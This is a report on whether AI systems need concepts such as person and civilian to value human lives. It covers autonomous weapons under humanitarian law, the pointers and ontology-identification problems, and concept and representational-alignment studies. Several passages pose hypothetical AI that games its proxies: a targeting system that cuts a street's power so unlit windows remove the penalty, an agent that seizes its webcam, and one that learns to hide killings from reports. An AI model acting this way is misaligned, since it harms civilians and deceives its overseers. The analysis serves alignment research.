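# Whether AI systems need human-centred concepts to value human lives and avoid civilian harm

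## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-centred concepts are categories such as person, life, home and civilian, which people use to identify what they care about and whom they must not harm. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether a machine needs such categories of its own to value human lives, or even just to avoid taking them. Military lawyers face a similar question, because much of the law of war depends on telling civilians from combatants.

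Autonomous weapons are a concrete case of this question. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, uses the term for weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, movement, shape, speed, weight and sound among the possible triggers. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature and direction of travel of a type of military vehicle. A landmine has about the simplest profile possible, a weight on a plate.

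Suppose a more elaborate system searches a district from the air. It scores every vehicle on how closely it resembles an enemy truck and how much its loss would slow the enemy, then strikes in order of score. Its model of the world includes trucks, roads, fuel and speeds, but no people. If a family flees in a utility truck of the same make, the model represents it only as a truck. The ICRC describes almost exactly this risk, that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by soldiers may strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. To spare the family, the system would need some addition, perhaps a category for people and a reason for that category to affect the choice of target. A rule that never mentions people, such as a ban on striking anything on that road, might also work, as might an operator who must approve each strike.

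### Concepts, scores and proxies

In a machine, a concept is an internal category that the system uses to sort, predict or choose. It need not have a word attached. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but the "abilities view" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits machines fairly well. On this view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Researchers who study animal behaviour often use a similarly modest notion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they tend to ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a category, while psychologists and philosophers more often require some processing that goes beyond perception.

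An ontology is the set of things and properties a system uses to model the world. A simple chess program's ontology includes pieces, squares and legal moves, but not whether an opponent is tired. Two ontologies can use the same word for different concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both speak of "motion", although the first is explaining changes of quality and the second the paths of projectiles. They also describe a young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a squat one, and believes the tall glass holds more. Because the child lacks the concept of volume, child and adult may fail to agree on a fair division of juice even if both want one.

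Sensors supply some of the information in a model, and the system must infer the rest. An inferred quantity is called a latent variable. For example, no camera directly records whether anyone lives in a building, but lit windows, washing on a line and a car that comes and goes are all relevant evidence. Someone who counts only the lit windows is using a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the thing that matters. A proxy misleads when it no longer matches what it stands for, as when a timer lights an empty house or a family sits through a blackout. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to associate the label "wolf" with the snow behind the wolves, and so would presumably fail on a wolf standing on grass.

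A score is the number that a system's makers train it, or tell it, to make large. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial and reward, this is called a reward function. The score determines which action ranks highest. Something that is not in the score and does not affect anything in it makes no difference to what the system does, however accurately the system models it.

### Three senses of having the concept of a person

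Someone who asks whether a machine has the concept of a person may be asking whether it can tell people from other things (recognition), whether it uses the category to forecast what will happen (prediction), or whether what happens to people counts in its choices (weight).

A system can recognise people and predict their behaviour yet give them no weight, as a hypothetical traffic-light controller shows. Its cameras tell pedestrians from cyclists, cars and dogs almost without error. It forecasts how many pedestrians will arrive when a school lets out, and how long they will wait before walking to another junction. The city scores it only on vehicles per hour. It would therefore hold schoolchildren at the kerb for as long as this kept the cars moving. Better forecasts would make things worse for them, because the controller could then find the exact wait at which most people give up.

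The city's score is S = V, where V is the number of vehicles that pass in an hour. A score that gave pedestrians weight might be S = V − wP, where P is the number of minutes that pedestrians spend waiting and w is the number of vehicles that each minute counts for. If w is zero, pedestrians still affect the lights, but only as rain does, by changing the forecasts of V. Raising w above zero requires no change to the cameras or the forecasts, but somebody has to decide to raise it, and by how much. Even then P is a proxy, since an old woman who cannot cross in the time that the green light allows may add very few minutes to it.

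A system that gives weight to human lives can also fail to protect them if it doesn't recognise the people at risk. Rane and colleagues attribute a self-driving Uber's fatal collision with a jaywalking pedestrian to the car's lack of any concept of crossing the street without a crosswalk. If they are right, a heavier penalty for hitting pedestrians would not have helped by itself, because the penalty applies only to what the model registers as a pedestrian. They also caution researchers who test for concepts that a model's internal representations may correspond to human ones without the model using them as people do.

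### Human beings, persons and civilians

"Human being" is a biological category, meaning a member of the human species. "Person" is a moral category, meaning someone whose life and interests count for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about who qualifies, for instance whether an embryo or a great ape does. "Civilian" is a legal category. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian as, roughly, any person who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.

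In war, people often belong to some of these categories but not others. A soldier is a human being and a person but not a civilian. The *Additional Protocol I* nevertheless forbids attacks on a soldier who is unconscious from wounds or has clearly surrendered. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting remains a civilian but loses protection while participating. The Protocol also forbids attacks on a pilot parachuting from an aircraft in distress but gives no such protection to descending paratroopers, although a heat sensor would register much the same thing in both cases.

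Whether a civilian is a lawful target sometimes depends on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he does it for personal gain, but if he does it to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. This status is hard to infer because no sensor records a motive and a person can pass from target to protected within seconds. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such judgements to numerical values in a target profile. Its argument is strongest against the weapons it describes, which have fixed, generalised profiles. A system that took in much more context would need a separate test, and the ICRC grants that these decisions are already hard for humans.

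### The legal duties in attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), places three main duties on anyone who attacks, which the ICRC explains in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017). Under the duty of distinction, an attacker must always tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian train can become a military objective while it carries weapons.

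Even when the target is lawful, proportionality requires the attacker to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precautions are the practical steps of checking that the target is what it seems, choosing weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm, and giving warning where circumstances permit. *Additional Protocol I* adds that an attacker must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

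These duties require different things of the person or system choosing what to attack. Distinction requires recognising which people and objects are civilian. Proportionality requires forecasting how many civilians an attack would kill or injure, then judging how much those losses weigh against the military advantage. The rule about choosing between objectives requires ranking them by danger to civilians. A score that ranks trucks by military value supplies the military side of the proportionality judgement but not the weight of civilian losses.

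The legal duties, however, bind the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, not the machine. In the ICRC's view, those humans cannot delegate the judgement of lawfulness to a machine process. A commander might therefore meet the duties with a weapon that does not recognise civilians, if he has made sure that none are within its reach. According to the ICRC, users of most current autonomous weapons deploy them where there are no civilians or put up barriers to keep civilians out.

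### What "value alignment" means

Value alignment is the attempt to make a system pursue what people value, rather than obey particular limits. People use the term loosely. Rane and colleagues quote one definition of it as AI that "does what it morally ought to do", as judged by an individual or a society. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) instead presents alignment as a continuing, two-way process between people and machines, which no simple objective can describe.

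In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how loosely the field uses the term "values". They took four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human preferences and feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two annotators then answered thirteen questions about each paper. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated values as measurable, and that 91% named no group whose values the system should follow. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, typically as a rater's choice between two answers from a language model. Training turns these preferences into a score.

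The percentages are less reliable than they look. All four starting papers belong to the tradition of learning from preferences, which makes a high count for preferences likely, and the sample stops in 2024. Smart and colleagues put the annotators' average agreement at around 85%, but their question-by-question figures average nearer 70%. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, and much of that agreement could be chance. Still, even a figure considerably lower than 79% would support the main finding that researchers often call a system "value-aligned" without specifying which values, or whose.

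The word "aligned" needs particular care when the purpose is to harm some people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Harming virtuously?*, a report on a 2024 panel discussion, discusses what value alignment could mean when harm is an intended outcome. A weapon that strikes only lawful targets, exactly as its commander wishes, is aligned with the commander and perhaps with the law. It is hardly aligned with the soldiers it kills, whose lives are also human lives. Avoiding civilian harm and valuing human lives are therefore separate standards, and a weapon could avoid civilian harm while giving no weight to the lives the law permits it to take. Leah West, a scholar of international affairs on the panel, observed that nothing in IHL obliges anyone to act with integrity or honesty.

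### Three positions and where they part

One view is that AI systems need human-centred concepts, because a system cannot value lives unless something in its model represents them. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, support this view by arguing that what people value, and what they can value, depends on the concepts they use. The pointers problem, the difficulty of tying a score to the right item in a system's own model, is part of the same line of argument. A rival view is that capable systems will form these concepts anyway, because people cause so much of what happens in the world that a system could hardly predict it well without a category for them. Others hold that limits on behaviour can replace the concepts, such as penalties for side effects, rules about where a system may act, or human approval. The ICRC proposes limits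 of this kind, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to situations without civilians.

The disagreement is partly about whether AI systems form human-centred concepts on their own. If they do, the concepts could be strictly necessary and still require no special effort. It is also about whether proxies can handle the same cases as the concepts. A fenced zone or a list of addresses may work where little changes, but with the parachuting pilot and the weapons thief, the right answer changes while the measurable features stay the same. Military scores that left people out altogether are a harsher test of proxies.

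The remaining dispute is whether having the concepts is enough. The ability to recognise civilians and predict harm to them might well come with capability, since both help a system score highly, whatever the score measures. Giving weight to civilian lives doesn't come with capability in this way, because it doesn't help with every objective. A targeting system with an excellent model of where civilians live could use it to avoid them or to find them, and its forecasts would be equally accurate either way.

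## The argument that a system cannot value what it cannot represent

The simplest form of the argument that AI systems need human-centred concepts starts from how a system chooses its actions. The system reduces information about a situation to an internal state, which includes whatever it remembers and any maps it carries. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, uses only that state. Write s(x) for the state that situation x produces. If s(x) = s(y), no later calculation from the state can distinguish x from y, so the policy must choose the same action in both, or give each action the same probability in both if it chooses partly at random.

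### A depot and a radar

Suppose a targeting system can strike one of two objects. An ammunition depot with a military value of 10 points stands in a street with 12 residents, and a radar with a military value of 7 points stands in an empty field. If the system has no variable for residents, it compares 10 with 7 and picks the depot, and it would do the same if the street had 200 residents or none.

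If the system is given a count of residents and deducts 1 point for each, the depot scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the system chooses the radar. Any deduction above a quarter of a point per resident would be enough, because 12 quarters equal the depot's lead of 3. If the designers instead deduct a point for each lit window, and each resident happens to light one, the depot also scores −2 on an ordinary evening. In a blackout, the number of lit windows falls to zero and the system strikes the depot, even though the residents are still there.

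| What the score deducts | Depot | Radar | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7 | Depot |
| 1 point per resident | −2 | 7 | Radar |
| 1 point per lit window, ordinary evening | −2 | 7 | Radar |
| 1 point per lit window, blackout | 10 | 7 | Depot |

Penalising the system for deaths during training would not make up for a missing variable, because the system would still have to treat all such depots alike. Suppose half of them stand in streets with 12 residents and half in deserted streets, and the system cannot tell the streets apart. A penalty of 1 point per death would average 6 points per depot, so training would lower the value of every depot to 4. The system would then choose the radar every time, even over depots it could strike without hurting anyone. If only one depot in ten stood among residents, the average penalty would be 1.2 points, every depot would score 8.8, and the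 system would strike them all, including those among residents.

The argument therefore proves only that a system must contain some quantity that varies with the presence of people, under the conditions in which it operates, if it is to strike depots in deserted streets and spare those in inhabited ones. Body heat, phone signals, a census figure for each address or an operator's report might do in place of the human concept of a person. A system that never strikes anything near a street needs none of these. The argument does not settle whether a proxy can match the human concept in unfamiliar cases.

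### The pointers problem

The designers meant to protect residents, but they attached the deduction to lit windows, which are only evidence that residents are there. A system that plans several steps ahead could exploit this by cutting the power to the street, waiting for the windows to go dark and striking the depot for the full 10 points. If the score depended on the residents themselves, cutting the power would not raise it, but warning them to leave might.

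John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on a discussion site for alignment researchers, argues that this mistake is hard to avoid because of what human values are about. Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner whose model of the world is a network of causes and effects. A few variables in the network are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye. Most are latent, such as trees, cars, other people, and whether those people are happy. The person's utility, u(X), measures how good a given state X of these variables is. Since nobody knows X for certain, the person picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)].

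The person still values X itself. Someone may want a missing acquaintance to be living happily somewhere and never find out whether they are. People also want strangers to be happy, including strangers they will never think about. They can do this without working out how good the whole world is, because a choice only requires comparing the parts of the world it changes. If utility is a sum over many people and a decision affects only one of them, the other terms cancel.

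An AI serving this person should make u(X) large, rather than the person's estimate of it. But X consists of variables in the person's model. These may match nothing in the AI's model, and the available data may not determine their values. The pointers problem is to identify what these variables refer to in the world or in another model, and to say what it would mean for a variable to correspond to something there.

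Wentworth illustrates the danger with an AI that shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is under way in a remote country, but the pictures happen not to show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. Occasionally the pictures include a news photograph of mass graves, and people rank that world low. From these rankings the AI may learn to avoid worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, and so to prefer killings that stay hidden. The rankings follow E[u(X) | D], where D is the pictures, and an AI can raise that number by improving the world or by selecting the pictures. A targeting system trained on commanders' reactions to damage reports could go wrong in the same way, by favouring strikes whose victims would not appear in the reports.

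Wentworth argues that asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures, though seemingly safer, only shifts the difficulty. People cannot foresee all the consequences of an action, and their model of the world may be wrong. Some actions are missing from the model entirely, as genetic engineering would have been from a premodern one.

People's behaviour cannot settle the matter either, as a short proof in the discussion below the essay shows. For any utility function u over latent variables X, we can define another, u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, a], where o is what the person observes and a is what the person does. Someone with u′ values only observations and actions, yet behaves exactly like someone with u. If a commander spares every street with lit windows, and the windows are his only evidence of residents, his decisions cannot show whether he values the residents or the windows.

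One commenter on the essay objects that an advanced AI will know what people mean by their words, and even what they would mean if their concepts were more coherent. The AI would then have a variable for whatever "resident" refers to, and people could pick it out by using the word. In reply, Wentworth describes an AI trained to make someone press a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

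The commenter accepts this but calls it a separate "motivation problem". An alien might learn our understanding of happiness through a long conversation and still not care whether anyone is happy. Wentworth answers that somebody must still specify the goal well enough for a system to use it, and that this specification is the pointer. Their disagreement is partly about where to draw a boundary. Like the traffic-light controller example, it distinguishes recognising and predicting people from giving them weight. The commenter's reply addresses only recognition and prediction.

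Even there, according to another commenter, "understanding what I mean" could mean that the AI's variable covers the same things in the world as the speaker's, or just that the AI predicts very well how the speaker will use the word. A targeting system could do the second without the first. Suppose it predicts flawlessly which buildings officers will label "inhabited". Its variable represents the officers' labels, including their mistakes, so it would not register families hiding in a building that every officer believes to be empty.

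Some human concepts refer to nothing real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, when an accurate model of the world has no variable that corresponds to ghosts. Trees, by contrast, are a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree yields information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. People look much more like trees than ghosts in this respect, and the case that capable systems will form the concept of a person unprompted starts from this similarity. The pointers problem is a reason to expect difficulty in attaching a score to that concept, but much less reason to expect a good model of the world to lack it.

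Wentworth ends by arguing that an AI that uses the human's model of the world will repeat the human's errors in its predictions, but a better model of its own may not contain the variables that human values depend on.

### When the model beneath a goal changes

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, examines the second half of this dilemma using a much simpler goal than human welfare. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the vagueness of human values cannot explain any failure.

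One approach is to let the agent learn its own model of the world. The article uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its sensory input and gives the most weight to the programs that predict best. The best predictor may contain an excellent model of the world, but its format is unknown, so nobody can write code to count the diamonds in it. The designers do know the format of the agent's webcam signal, so they could reward pictures of diamonds instead. The agent would then do best by taking control of the webcam and feeding it such pictures.

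The alternative is to fix the format of the program's models in advance. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They allow only models in which atoms are basic objects, give carbon the number 6, and score the program on objects of type 6 bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Then the program receives evidence of nuclear physics. A human chemist would conclude that a carbon atom consists of a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and go on making diamonds. The program cannot, because none of its allowed models contains nuclei. The simplest allowed model that fits the evidence is a giant computer, built of basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the webcam. The program would try to increase the diamonds in the imagined universe containing this computer, and diamonds in the real universe would no longer affect its score.

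The article calls the missing step "utility rebinding", which means redefining the terms of a goal so that they refer to the right things in the new model. It offers no formula for doing this and identifies none elsewhere. A more efficient way of representing the same objects would be enough to cause the problem, even without a revolution in physics.

A software update might remove residents from a targeting system's score. Suppose the old model lists buildings and the number of residents in each, and the score deducts a point for each resident. The new model replaces the buildings with a finer map of heat, movement and phone signals. It predicts better but has no entry called "residents". If the software reads the missing entry as zero, it deducts nothing and the depot is worth 10 points again, even though the system has better information about the people in the street than before.

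Rebinding can also involve moral decisions. After learning about neutrons, a diamond maximiser would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people describe minds in terms of their parts, they find beings with only some of those parts, and anyone who redefines "person" in those terms decides how much such beings matter. The engineers who repair the targeting system would face a smaller version of this problem when they looked at a map of bodies and movements and had to decide whether a night watchman or a passing driver counts as a resident.

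A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argues that writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it could never have worked. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism to learn what the word refers to under a new physics. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently gave much the same response. The commenter still grants that getting agents "to actually care about stuff in the real world" is a real problem.

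The objection has become stronger since, because large language models learn how to use words from data, not from an ontology written by hand. It is weaker where engineers attach a penalty to a named database field, as in the update that lost the residents. The article acknowledges that programmers who can read each change to a model might keep the goal attached themselves.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay notes that De Blanc had earlier described a similar "ontological crisis" in an agent that changes its own model, and sketches a more formal repair. Engineers would define the reward r once, on a coarse model that never changes. They would accept a more detailed model only if it came with a function f from its states to those of the coarse model, so that the reward for a detailed state z is r(f(z)). If the coarse model contained a count of residents, engineers could not install the map of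 heat and movement without also specifying how to count residents from it. This repair keeps a human category permanently in the system, which fits the view that such categories are needed, but its success depends on choosing the right categories at the start.

### Misreading what people know

Wentworth and Arbital argue from imagined agents. In their 2023 paper on concept alignment, Rane and colleagues put a related claim into equations and tested it on a small scale. They worked with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. If ζ is the observed sequence of situations and actions and R a candidate reward function, the observer computes

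P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

To work out P(ζ | R), the observer normally assumes that the person plans with a correct model, T, of where each action leads. People often plan with something simpler, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as T̃. Their observer therefore infers the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

The difference between ignorance and callousness matters if a machine learns from soldiers. Suppose a commander strikes the depot, worth 10 points, and leaves the radar, worth 7. Let w be the weight he gives to each resident. An observer who assumes he knew about the 12 residents will conclude that 10 − 12w was more than 7, so w is below a quarter of a point. If he thought the street was deserted, his choice is no evidence about w. A machine that adopted the observer's conclusion would mistake his ignorance for callousness, and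 would then give residents too little weight even when it knew they were there.

Rane and colleagues use an earlier theorem to limit how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. Let γ be the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay, and let R_max be the largest reward available at any step. The mismatch is the largest total difference between the probabilities that T and T̃ give to what happens next. Then

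gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch.

If rewards range from 0 to 1, the discount is 0.9 and the mismatch is 0.1 (equivalent to moving five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another), the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The largest possible return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A small error about what someone believes could therefore reduce the return by up to nine-tenths of the maximum.

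This is only an upper limit, however. Rane and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but that concerns the worst case and doesn't indicate the usual loss. Once the mismatch passes about 0.11, the bound exceeds 10 and rules nothing out. The bound also depends heavily on how much future rewards count in the task. With a discount of 0.5 and the same mismatch, the possible loss is 0.2 out of a total of 2.

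The researchers simulated people walking through mazes to see whether such errors occur in practice. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal, with blue blocks of three-by-three squares in the way. Most of the squares were impassable, but some blocks had a notch, a lighter square that a walker could pass through. The researchers give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. If the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she does not realise it is unlocked, she will end up at the restaurant.

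There were four types of simulated walker, which differed in whether they understood notches and whether they preferred pink or yellow. Each type had a path through three mazes. For three of the types, an observer that inferred only the reward did about as well as one that also inferred the construal. The fourth type preferred pink but did not understand notches, so it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The reward-only observer wrongly inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

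The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. For the difficult type, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% for the others. The human answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the joint observer and 0.76 with those of the reward-only observer. But each correlation is based on only four points, one for each type of walker, and the instructions had told participants that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who overlooks the notches. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation once they have it, but is weaker evidence that they think of it unprompted.

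The result is also narrower than the paper's title, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, suggests. The observer that failed had the concept of a notch but wrongly assumed that the walker had it too. The experiment is therefore about misreading other people's concepts, and a machine without a concept of a person would be a different and presumably worse case. The joint observer succeeded because the researchers had specified which feature the walkers might overlook. They acknowledge that a hard-coded list would clearly not be enough in the real world, where people may overlook countless features.

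### Similarity and harmful choices

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) came closer to the original claim by asking whether a machine that sorts actions as people do learns human values faster and does less harm while learning. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. For each of ten values, including morality, compassion and honesty, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, and their judgments were used to build a similarity matrix, a table covering all 1,225 pairs.

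The researchers then built the same kind of matrix from each of 20 language models. They measured representational alignment, which is how closely a system's similarity judgments match people's, as the rank correlation between each model's matrix and the human one. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

The researchers gave each matrix to a simple learning program as its only information about how the actions relate. They kept the matrix fixed, so the program could learn which actions people approve of but could not change how they were grouped. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of 10 actions drawn from a set of 25 and received the human rating of its choice. Choices rated below 50 counted as bad. The program then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

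Such a program predicts the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones. After people penalise it for stealing candy, it will avoid other thefts only if its matrix places them near the first. A targeting system that lost points for hitting a school would be more likely to spare a clinic if it grouped buildings by who uses them. If it grouped them by size and roof shape, it might spare a barracks instead.

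The results for morality on unseen actions fit this account. Programs with better-aligned matrices chose actions with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices (−0.69). Both correlations were stronger, at about 0.77 in magnitude, when Wynn and colleagues measured alignment only on pairs of one seen and one unseen action. They had predicted from their mathematical analysis that these pairs would matter most. For every other value except the difficulty of an action, better alignment also went with higher ratings on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty varies too much from person to person to follow a shared representation.

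The evidence on harm during learning is weaker. For morality, alignment correlated at 0.36 with the average rating and at +0.14 with the number of bad choices, so the better-aligned programs made slightly more bad choices. The same happened with compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to borderline acts rated just under 50, and report that the better-aligned programs made far fewer severely bad choices, which is consistent with their higher average ratings. But the researchers found this explanation only after seeing the result, and the total number of bad choices does not support the claim that alignment makes learning safer.

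They also ran simulations in which they gradually corrupted a perfect matrix. These produced stronger correlations, between 0.65 and 0.75 with the average score and between −0.70 and −0.80 with the number of immoral actions. But the perfect matrix came directly from the scores that the programs had to learn, so a program that received it had much of the answer in advance.

A more telling comparison used a matrix unrelated to morality, which rated actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of letters and spaces. With this matrix, a program learning morality made an average of 594 bad choices in 1,000 steps, against 38 with the human matrix. On unseen actions the figures were 438 and 18. When the researchers rewarded long descriptions instead of moral actions, the length matrix did better during learning. Human-like representations therefore help with learning human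 values in particular rather than with learning in general, so training a system for some other purpose is less likely to produce them.

Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment. Their results also cast doubt on whether a close match is necessary. In a further test, nine language models trained as chatbots read the actions as text and chose among them directly. Most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, and the worst made about three. The correlations with alignment shrank to 0.10 for the average rating and −0.16 for immoral choices. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, since nearly every model did well. The chatbots included versions of GPT-4 whose similarity matrices correlated at only 0.30 to 0.40 with the human one. A modest resemblance to human similarity judgements was apparently enough on this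 task, at least for models already trained on human preferences. The comparison is rough, because the human raters judged how similar two actions were and the models judged how "related" they were.

Both studies are now old by the standards of the field. Rane and colleagues worked with small planning programs in 2023, and the newest models that Wynn and colleagues tested date from 2024. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) takes the ordering further, with a theory that value alignment depends on aligning "state representations", roughly how a person and a machine each represent a situation. On this theory, training a system on values before the two match would force labels onto representations that the receiver cannot process. The paper's minimum requirement is that an AI be able to estimate which representation its output draws on and show this in a form that suits the user.

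The paper also grants that current methods, including training on human feedback, work well in settings where the representations already match tacitly. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the chatbots' good results but harder to test, because a defender can say afterwards that the representations must have matched if training succeeded and did not if it failed. A fair test would have to measure the match before anyone knows how the system behaves, as Wynn and colleagues could do with their frozen matrices.

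## The view that capable systems will form the concepts anyway

Some categories help so much with prediction that almost any capable learner should find them. A category for people, for instance, would improve forecasts of traffic, electricity use or bakery queues. On this view, a strong system will probably form a concept of a person during training, so designers need not supply one.

One reason for doubt, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make the same testable predictions and yet have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reply that concepts match far more often in practice than this possibility suggests. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things it might mean. Researchers find structure that humans can interpret inside neural networks,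 and they can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. This evidence does not guarantee a match in any given case, and the paper's theorem is about when a match is guaranteed.

### When two models must share a variable

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements at opposite ends of a room. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable A and Bob with a latent variable B, and their explanations may have nothing else in common. Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, meaning that anyone who knew the value of B could work out A.

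The theorem relies on two conditions. Under mediation, the latent variable accounts for everything that connects the observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).

Rolls of a loaded die are an example. Early rolls help to predict later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded, and someone who already knew that would learn nothing more from them. Under redundancy, either observation is enough to work out the latent variable:

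A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For instance, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle frame reveals the frame's colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas gives the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

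Their central result is that a mediator determines any redundant quantity. Suppose B mediates between X₁ and X₂, so that the two observations are independent once B is fixed, and suppose either observation alone is enough to work out R. With B fixed, the value of R worked out from X₁ must be independent of the value worked out from X₂. These are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary, so fixing B also fixes R. Any variable Bob uses to explain why a measurement at one end of the container predicts a measurement at the other must therefore determine the temperature, even if he has no concept of heat.

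If Alice's variable A is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. No other kind of variable gives her this guarantee. Bob could use the raw observation X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice must be able to compute A from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so she must be able to compute A from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

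The result still holds approximately when there are small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. In their worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The more common side in one batch can nearly always be predicted from the other batch, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for complete ignorance. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

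The guarantee is only that someone could compute Alice's variable from Bob's, even if Bob never does. If Bob simply stores X₁, the temperature could be worked out from what he stores, but his model does not represent it explicitly. Wentworth and Lorell argue separately and informally that learners will tend to represent natural latents explicitly. A system with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that connects its observations, and a system that must handle missing inputs should favour information that every input carries. They also note that a natural latent does not always exist.

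### Bodies, civilians and the worth of a life

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to people. The test below is this report's extension of the theorem, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose two cameras briefly view the same doorway, and each view alone leaves a 1% chance of error about whether a human body is there, or about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. By the theorem, any model that fully explains how the two views are related leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether a body is there. Both views also depend on the person's height, clothing and posture, so the presence of a body is not a perfect mediator. But the theorem needs only Bob's variable to mediate, and a category that included these details would come close to a natural latent. A capable system that watches inhabited streets should therefore have the information to tell that people are in them.

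Legal status is much harder to determine from a single view. Whether a man is a civilian depends on his role, and whether the law protects him also depends on what he is doing. One camera may show him eating breakfast with his children, and another may show him digging beside a road at noon, when he could be repairing a drain or laying a mine. If each view leaves a 30% chance of error about whether he is protected, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the theorem's bound is 1.76 bits. The bound rules nothing out, because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit.

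Longer observation, such as a month of surveillance, or a list of personnel might show who belongs to an armed force. These would help less in identifying direct participation in hostilities, which can begin and end within minutes. A system could learn the category "civilian" from legal texts, but accurate predictions of what its cameras will see do not guarantee that it will form the category.

The worth of a life is not observable. Alice and Bob could agree about how many residents a strike would kill and disagree completely about how bad that would be. Similarly, changing the weight w that the traffic-light controller gave to pedestrians' waiting time did not change the controller's information about pedestrians. What people say about the value of life is observable, and a system might predict it very well, but those opinions could still have no effect on the system's score.

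### Do networks converge?

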